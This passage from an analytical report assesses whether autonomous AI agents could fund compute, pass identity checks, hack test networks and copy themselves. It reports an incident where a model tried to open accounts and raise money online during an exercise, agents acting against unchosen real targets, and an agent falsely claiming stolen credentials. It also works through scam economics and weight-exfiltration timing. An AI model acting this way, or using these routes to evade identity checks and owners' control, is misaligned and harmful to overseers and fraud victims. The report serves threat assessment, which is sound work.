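Some agents acted in ways that could attract attention, though they weren't trying to hide anything. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and eventually filled the disk. On a company's server, a full disk is likely to lead an administrator to investigate. The November scores don't measure whether agents have got better at anticipating this kind of reaction. The new evaluations that METR's staff rejected suggest that agents' judgement was still improving more slowly than their coding, though designing a test is a different skill from avoiding notice.

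### What the tests provide

All these tests spare the agent some of the work it would have to do alone. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and METR's staff often have to restart runs because the testing system or a task has broken. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent starts with a project that a client has already defined. OpenAI's agents work on the company's machines, for researchers who want them to succeed.

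Nobody in these tests tries to stop the agent. If it makes a mistake in OSWorld 2.0, it may lose credit, but no administrator changes its password or closes its account. The agent also gets ready-made accounts with consistent message histories and records. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of email, banking and business sites, partly because live sites block automated visitors. An agent working alone on live sites would have to deal with those blocks and open its own accounts before it could begin the kind of task in OSWorld 2.0.

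## Can an agent obtain its own money, accounts and computing power?

An agent that has lost its owner's support needs computing power, an account to rent it with and money to pay for it. In tests, agents have rented servers but struggled to pass identity checks. It is less clear whether they could earn enough to keep running, and this depends heavily on the model. At current prices, a small model costs about $35 a day to run and a very large one costs more than $10,000 a day.

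### What a model costs to run

The main constraint is memory. To answer at a useful speed, a model normally needs all its weights to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and each commonly takes one byte. A model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of the largest open-weight models of 2025, therefore needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

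Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. Sixteen of them, the contents of two standard servers, hold 1,280 GB, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October. An index of completed transactions stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, and the median advertised price, from 36 listings, was $3.53. For one day, the sum is:

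16 chips × 24 hours × $2.74 = $1,052

At the advertised price it is $1,356. A new customer renting at short notice would probably pay closer to the second figure.

The developers of the leading closed-weight models don't publish the models' sizes, so the table below uses a high guess of ten trillion parameters. A small model, with 30 billion parameters, fits easily on a single workstation card with 96 GB of memory. Such a card typically rented for about $1.46 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

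| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware | Rent per day | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model, 30 billion parameters | 30 GB | 1 workstation card | $35 | $13,000 |
| Large model, 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | $1,050–$1,360 | $384,000–$495,000 |
| Very large model, 10 trillion parameters | 10,000 GB | 160 H100s | $10,500–$13,600 | $3.8–$4.9 million |

These rough figures leave out storage, data transfer and spare machines. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the hardware needed by about half, usually with some loss of quality. The costs are per copy of the weights. Chips process many requests together, so one copy can serve many agents, and the cost per agent can be much lower than the figures in the table.

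For light use, an agent would spend less by paying to use a developer's model than by renting chips. Each attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 office task cost about $72 with Claude Opus 4.8, so a day's rent on the 16 chips would pay for about 15 attempts. But the agent would still depend on that developer.

An agent can therefore stay independent cheaply only if it runs on a small model. Small models are generally much worse than large ones at the work this requires, but renting computing power for a large model costs at least 30 times as much.

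### Renting servers and proving identity

RepliBench, a set of tests AISI published in April 2025, includes tasks on obtaining resources. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and a family can include easier and harder variants of the same kind of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five leading models AISI tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest variants.

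The models could start servers at cloud providers, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks, which banks, payment firms and some cloud companies use to verify a customer's identity, often by asking for official documents. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved where they were still weak or if people helped them.

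Unlike most of the other tasks, passing an identity check takes more than skill at ordinary computer work. An agent can learn to rent a server from the provider's instructions and a few failed attempts, but it has no identity documents of its own, so it could pass a document check only by deceiving the provider or with a person's help.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at the later stages, when an agent has to set up copies of itself and keep them running.

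The institute gives results for whole stages, so a rise in a stage's average does not show that the models had learned to pass identity checks. They could have become better at buying computing power while still failing when asked for a passport.

The tests used simulated services and were also easier than the real actions, which the UK AI Security Institute says they simplify. A real cloud provider may review a new account days after approving it, and a bank may query a payment after the server has started. A test that ends when the server starts doesn't measure whether the agent would still have the server a week later. The Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that several of the necessary abilities are improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

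Those results come from models more than a year old. Agents have since become far better at general computer work, so they would probably score higher on renting and configuring servers today. Any improvement on identity checks is harder to guess, for the reason above.

### Could an agent pay its own rent?

Suppose an agent earns $200 per freelance job. To rent 16 H100s, it would need to be paid for five to seven jobs every day.

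Claude Fable 5.2 completed the most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but its weights are closed, so an agent could run its own copy only if someone had stolen them. An agent on rented chips would more likely use an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, the best open model today is about as good as the closed models of mid-2026, which automated roughly 8% to 16% of the projects. At those rates, the agent would have to attempt about 30 to 80 jobs a day to get paid for enough of them.

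This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some clients would accept work below a professional's standard. It is too generous in other ways. An agent that usually delivered bad work would soon have poor reviews and few clients. A freelancer also has to find each project, agree a price and have an account that can receive the money. A small model would need only one $200 job every five or six days, but it would be less likely to complete one.

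An agent that earned money would also have to spend it sensibly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that have a wallet and buy information for a client from sellers, some of whom are dishonest. Its payment system lets a client authorise an agent to pay for data one request at a time, and the agent can't undo a settled payment by correcting its answer. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters.

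An agent with that weakness would be easy to overcharge. If a dishonest provider billed it twice for each day's computing, and it paid the second bill about half the time, its computing costs would rise by about 50%. The benchmark also shows that an agent can do accurate work and still waste money, for example by valuing a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing.

An agent often wouldn't have to earn money, because people are giving agents access to it. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for agents and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. This suggests that more agents could handle money. The study doesn't show how many do, because it counted listings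 and did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems able to acquire, manage and spend resources are a "qualitatively new class" of AI. That description is reasonable for an agent that covers its own costs, but an agent spending from a client's wallet is in a weaker position, because the client can empty the wallet or withdraw permission. The agent could try to move the money out of the client's reach, but it would need its own account, and the theft might prompt the client to investigate.

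### How much crime could bring in

Crime is the other source of income in threat models. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission figures showing that consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud, up 25% from the year before. It also puts the scam economy of Southeast Asia at more than $70 billion.

At the lower price, a year's rent for one copy of a trillion-parameter model is about $384,000, or 0.003% of those American losses. A thousand copies would cost about $384 million a year, or 3% of the losses. So the total amount of fraud wouldn't prevent an agent from funding one copy, but an agent that wanted a thousand would have to become one of the larger criminal businesses in the country or find other income. These comparisons show only orders of magnitude, because victims don't report every loss, and they don't measure how much an agent could take.

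An agent would also have costs of its own. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether models will run a common marketplace scam, points out that an AI scammer pays for the computing behind every conversation, including those with people who never send money. If *c* is the average cost of a conversation, *p* is the share of people who pay and *v* is the average amount the scammer keeps, the fraud covers its costs only when:

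*p* × *v* > *c*

Cheaper models help the scammer by lowering *c*, while bank warnings lower *p* and reversed payments lower *v*. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* notes that banks can be liable to reimburse victims who were tricked into making a transfer, which gives banks a financial reason to detect scams early. Human criminals face the same condition with different costs. *I Do Intend to Deliver* cites an estimate by UN investigators that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have been forced to run online scams.

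Researchers have shown that models can do parts of this work, such as writing convincing fraudulent messages. Fang and colleagues, cited in the same study, built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish in an experiment. To make an income this way, an agent would also have to repeat the crime, receive the money, and keep it after victims complained to their banks. It could be caught at each of these steps, and it would still need an account to receive and keep the money.

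### One model's attempt to open an account

In at least one case, a model tried to open an account and raise money on the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this during a hacking exercise. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

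The model's plan required an account on a public registry of software packages. To register, it needed an email address, and to get one, it needed a phone number. It couldn't find a free phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It did eventually register an account.

The model never got the money it needed, which was presumably only the price of a phone number. Renting the hardware to run a large model costs far more, at over a thousand dollars a day. This was one episode, and the model may not have tried everything it could, since it was trying to win an exercise rather than build up savings. Still, it is direct evidence that a highly capable model had difficulty raising even a small sum.

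The identity requirements slowed the model down but didn't stop it. None of the refusals alerted anyone who could end the run, so they were unnoticed failures in the retry arithmetic set out earlier, and the model was free to try again. Anthropic found the episode only later, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. If someone had been watching the log live, the long search for a phone number would have been an obvious warning.

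The episode is also weak evidence of whether an agent could pass harder checks. An account for publishing free software is much less valuable than one that can run up a bill for 16 AI chips, and a company renting out the chips has more reason to find out who its customer is. The model ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its released models, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the model's actions. But an agent running on its own copy of open weights would have no such safeguards unless whoever set it up had added them.

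### Would checks on buyers stop such an agent?

People who study this threat disagree about how much customer checks would help. Those who expect them to work argue that crime may be hard to prevent, but spending the proceeds on computing power is easier to control. AI chips are expensive, a limited number of companies rent them out in quantity, and payments leave records. A larger group of agents could do more work, but it would also be easier to notice because it would need more hardware and leave more traces.

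Sceptics reply that large numbers of suitable chips are already spread around the world, that sellers and countries apply different standards, and that a person can buy on an agent's behalf. One careless seller might be enough, so checks would have to work nearly everywhere to keep an agent from getting any chips.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly answering different questions. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 16 chips, a normal order for a small company. A thousand copies need 16,000 chips, which cost more than $1 million a day. Checks too patchy to stop the first order could still make the second very difficult. They would then limit the size of a population of agents but not prevent one from starting. How reassuring this is depends on how much damage a small population could do.

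American rules on renting chips changed in November 2026. The government had previously held that using a computer remotely was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer in a country where the law restricted sales of those chips.

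BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

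The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The 16 chips for a trillion-parameter model come to about 2% of the threshold, and the 160 chips for a ten-trillion-parameter model to about 21%.

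The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, not to catch runaway agents. The licence requirement depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and an agent doesn't have one. An agent's rental could well be too small to matter under the rule, and might not involve a company from any of the listed countries.

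The rule may still help indirectly, because data centres can't apply it without knowing who their customers are. It requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on who owns or controls a customer, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, made strict know-your-customer procedures a condition of some chip exports to China, to prevent unauthorised remote use.

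Some companies have gone further than the November rule's threshold would suggest. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that Bitdeer blocked internet traffic from the listed countries and strengthened its identity reviews for all customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks smaller cloud companies for customer lists before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement. Customer lists would help more against large hidden operations than against an agent renting two servers under a plausible company name.

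None of these measures creates a general duty to find out who, or what, is behind every rental. There is also little law on agents themselves. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no jurisdiction had established a framework for deciding who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm, and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. A cloud provider that discovers an agent behind an account may therefore have no clear way to establish which person is responsible for it.

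The organisation that uses an agent can add its own check. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes approving a purchase from approving what the agent can do with it. For example, a company might let an agent spend $50 on a server that comes with a key for creating more servers. The payment is within budget, but the agent has gained a power that nobody considered.

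In this design, the system first quarantines anything the agent acquires. It then uses verified information from the provider to work out what the new account, key or server would allow the agent to do. It releases the resource only if those powers, combined with the ones the agent already has, stay within limits set for the task. This could prevent an agent from gradually collecting resources during ordinary work. It can't prevent purchases made outside the system, such as those by an agent that somebody is running on a machine elsewhere.

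Even after an agent has obtained an account, it has to keep paying for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls this a "hard resource constraint" because an agent cannot run without computing power, so whoever controls its resources has leverage over it. The paper uses the point to argue for a new kind of company through which AI agents would hold resources and be held to account. The same constraint applies to an agent that nobody has authorised. If its provider had a 10% chance each month of noticing something wrong and closing the account, the agent would have a 28% chance of keeping it for a year. To survive the closure, it would need a copy already running somewhere else.

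## How far do agents get when they attack test networks?

An agent that can't rent computers could try to take over somebody else's. By December 2026, the best agents could break into a small, well-protected test network in every run they finished, typically for less than $500. These tests don't measure how well agents keep control of a network, because they end once the agent has taken over and nobody tries to remove it.

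### Single challenges and whole networks

One of the two main ways researchers test hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent attacks a single system with a weakness and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove that it got in. AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with no security experience to ten or more years as a security expert. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

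A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where an agent has to use what it learns on one machine to get into the next. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, built the benchmark *CyScenarioBench* because models often did well on separate tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Taking over an organisation requires all three skills, so a range is better evidence of the danger than a set of single challenges.

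Range scores can be harder to interpret, though. When an agent stalls halfway through, the score doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of its plan.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether agents could break in.

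In March 2026, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed the range. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest.

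The best single run reached 22 steps. The study estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, less than AISI's later estimate, and about six hours for those 22 steps. Because the later steps take longer, the run covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, so counting steps overstates how close an unfinished attack came to success.

The study also found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular skill to achieve this.

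In AISI's April results, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens, about six more than with a limit of 10 million. If every further tenfold increase in tokens had added another six steps, the model would have needed nearly 40 billion tokens to average all 32. That would have cost about $32,000 at AISI's figure for this model of $85 per 100 million tokens. The trend might well not have held that far, but it suggests that an attacker could make up for some lack of skill by spending more money.

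Mythos Preview completed the range in April without the extra money, the first model to do so. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had first reported the GPT-5.5 result as 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that completes the range 45% of the time would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The rise from three completions for the earlier version of Mythos Preview to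 six for the newer one could therefore be luck, although the newer version also completed AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had not.

By July the range was too easy to separate the best models. Claude Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5, according to *It was in the system card*, a blog post quoting AISI's findings. Yet Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software weaknesses, and that it had not trained Opus 5 specifically for hacking. Completing "The Last Ones" probably depended more on carrying out a long plan than on finding difficult ways in. If so, general improvements that help agents with long office and programming tasks will also make them better at attacking poorly protected networks.

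### A better-protected network

AISI planted weaknesses in "The Last Ones" for the agent to find, but none in Zero Energy, a much harder range whose results it published on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

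The agent began with a network connection but no credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research zone, without hints about how. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, because an agent with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

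| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Seven models released up to February 2026 | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
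| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes agents that formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

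AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do. The results do suggest what the models could do if somebody stole the weights or got past the safeguards.

The network was also weaker than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than planned, one protection was off because it ran badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. In other respects, a real company might be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that large organisations accumulate. It also ran entirely on its own machines, so the result is a poor guide to how an agent would fare against cloud services, which most organisations now partly rely on.

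AISI said it expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists four tests of hacking ability, none of which involves attacking a test network. It describes the model as the strongest at hacking that Anthropic had released by September, but that doesn't allow a direct comparison with OpenAI's.

A second outside test of GPT-6 Astra, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had less alarming results. It used 226 challenges involving current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The difficulty labels are rough, since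 Irregular based them on predictions of how hard each challenge would be, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%).

The two results are compatible. To break one well-made product, an agent has to find a flaw in it. A network combines many products, settings and accounts, so an agent can succeed by exploiting how they fit together, even if it can't break the strongest of them.

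OpenAI assigned GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, but Irregular's failures on the hardest products are a reason to doubt the first.

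### What changes when somebody is defending

AISI's earlier ranges had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The chance of getting caught in the earlier retry calculation was therefore zero, and an agent could try something conspicuous, fail and try again as often as its budget allowed.

Even a small chance of detection at each step would matter over 32 steps. Suppose each step carried a 2% risk of detection, and detection ended the attack. An agent would get through all 32 steps undetected about 52% of the time, so an agent that completes 60% of its attempts in an undefended range would complete about 31%. With a 5% risk per step, it would complete about 12%. The real risks are unknown and would vary by organisation and by step.

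Zero Energy partly filled this gap with automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to detections. A team would have had some time to react. If an attack began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, it would finish at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, before many offices had checked their alerts. At GPT-6 Astra's median time, the attack would still be under way at midday on Sunday.

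*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges released in June, also includes defences on individual machines. Agents got past some of these defences, but their results varied widely from run to run. They also had trouble with the many steps that follow a break-in, and they left warning signs under pressure from the defences. These agents were older than the ones that solved Zero Energy, so current agents can probably do more.

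Some evidence suggests that stealth has improved more slowly than other attack skills. On the shorter tasks that Irregular gave to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra for attacking simulated networks, from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting weaknesses, and from 51% to 52% for evasion. This fits the weakness at stealth that METR found in early 2026.

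None of these tests covers what happens after the owner discovers the intrusion. The goal in Zero Energy was administrative control, the second level in the dental practice example, where the agent has the right to change things. The owner could then disconnect machines, cancel credentials and rebuild from clean copies, and a test of lasting control would have to allow that.

### How fast hacking skill is growing

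AISI also measures progress with a cyber time horizon, which works like METR's but uses only hacking tasks. AISI mostly uses a success rate of 80%, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. With that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. If *H*₀ is the horizon today and *d* is the doubling time in months, the horizon after *t* months is:

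*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. Organisations that planned their defences around the slower rate would have expected a horizon about half as long as the faster rate implies.

Other evidence supports the faster rate. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply about 4.2 months, and *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which combined five sets of tasks lasting from under a minute to several hours, found about five months.

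Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it would take more than two years to go from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, yet by spring 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks over eight hours on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

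The exact horizons of these newer models are very uncertain, partly because AISI's tasks, like METR's, have become too easy for them. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and had them estimate the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

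The tasks also leave out much of a real attack. Each is a self-contained exercise in finding and exploiting a weakness, so a rising horizon doesn't show that agents are improving as much at choosing a target or avoiding notice.

### When open-weight models catch up

The strongest of these models are closed-weight. How soon an agent running independently of any developer could have similar skill depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind.

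AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the test networks. On the network called "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled.

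Open-weight models are cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, which would help only if it sometimes succeeded.

If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would have matched the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump of April 2026. They might take longer, because a gap measured during steady progress may be a poor guide to how quickly others can copy a sudden advance. AISI also didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so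 its comparison probably understates their abilities slightly.

The gap gives defenders with access to the closed models a few months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can attack with a similar model that has no safeguards. A company that takes a year to install a security update would benefit little from this head start.

### Did AI help people finish an attack?

A person could use these abilities without handing the whole job to an agent. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Each person tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish, and half of the participants could use AI.

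The AI group did not do significantly better overall. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

Such a result doesn't rule out a real benefit. If the trial had 40 novices in each group, and half of each group finished because AI made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap of 18 percentage points or more about one time in ten. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, and it could hardly have detected one on the harder attacks, because so few people finished them. Refusals also hindered the people with AI, half of whom had at least one request turned down.

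The models were also old by the time RAND published. They included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in less than an hour, for a total of under $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no real hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a program hung.

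Better models explain only part of the change. In the trial, a person had to understand the AI's advice, type in the commands, notice what had gone wrong and ask again, whereas the agent did all of this itself. Testing the 2025 models as agents, or the 2026 models as chatbots, would have separated the effect of better models from the effect of removing the person. But the combined effect is what matters to someone planning an attack, and an obstacle that stopped nearly everyone in January had largely gone by April.

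One of the agent's successes was easier than it looked, because the agent used what a different model had left behind in an earlier attack on the same system. This led Sperisen and colleagues to warn that an organisation that only partly cleans up after one intrusion may make the next one faster and cheaper. They also concluded that tests without active defenders had become too easy to be informative.

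### Agents directed at real organisations

People have already used agents to attack real organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

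The agent was less independent than that share can suggest. People chose the targets, set up the system that directed the agent and approved the main steps. An agent that does 90% of the work but can't do the rest still depends on its operators. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic closed the accounts involved.

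The security startup Cathedral directed agents at Anthropic in October 2026. eSecurity Planet reported Cathedral's claim that its agents entered the company's business systems in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Here too, people had chosen the target and started the agents. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for outside security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed accepted research standards.

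In both cases, a person decided that the attack should happen. Agents have also acted against real targets that nobody had chosen, as in 10 of 122 runs of one AISI test, but those agents were trying to complete an exercise.

Anthropic said the Cathedral intrusion did not reach its model weights or source code. Access to salary records would not let an agent run a copy of Claude, though it is serious for the people listed in them.

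## Can an agent copy itself and keep running?

An agent that controls one server loses everything when the owner rebuilds that server, unless a copy of the agent is running somewhere else. By May 2026, experiments had shown that agents could copy an open-weight model onto a poorly protected machine with the right chips, and that the copy could then do the same to another machine. The experiments ended within hours, and nobody tried to remove the copies. None of the experiments tested whether an agent could keep copies running for months, or take the weights of a leading closed model from its developer.

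### Three kinds of copy

The easiest kind of copy is another session of a hosted model. The agent copies its harness, instructions and credentials to a second computer, which can be an ordinary office machine because the model stays in the developer's data centre. Both copies then depend on the same developer, which can stop them by cancelling the account. For this reason, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University chose open-weight models for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They point out that if OpenAI shut down the servers behind its o1 model, an agent built on o1 and its replica would both stop.

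Copying an open-weight model means moving the weights as well. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used a model with 122 billion parameters whose files take up about 119 GB. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the transfer takes:

119 × 8 = 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes

The machine receiving the copy needs two H100 chips to run that model. Once the copy is running, it doesn't depend on the original machine or the developer, so somebody has to find and stop each copy separately.

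The hardest kind of copying is taking a closed model's weights from the company that keeps them. If the model has ten trillion parameters, as guessed earlier, the file would be about 10,000 GB and would take 22 hours to move at the same speed. Because the file is so large, the company could stretch the transfer to nearly three years by letting only 10 GB a day leave the machines that hold the weights. An agent that got the weights out would then need about 160 H100s to run one copy, but the developer could no longer stop that copy by closing an account.

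| What the agent copies | Data to move | Hardware at the far end | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness of a hosted model | Little | An ordinary computer | The developer cancels the account |
| Open-weight model, 122 billion parameters | 119 GB | 2 H100s | Somebody stops every copy |
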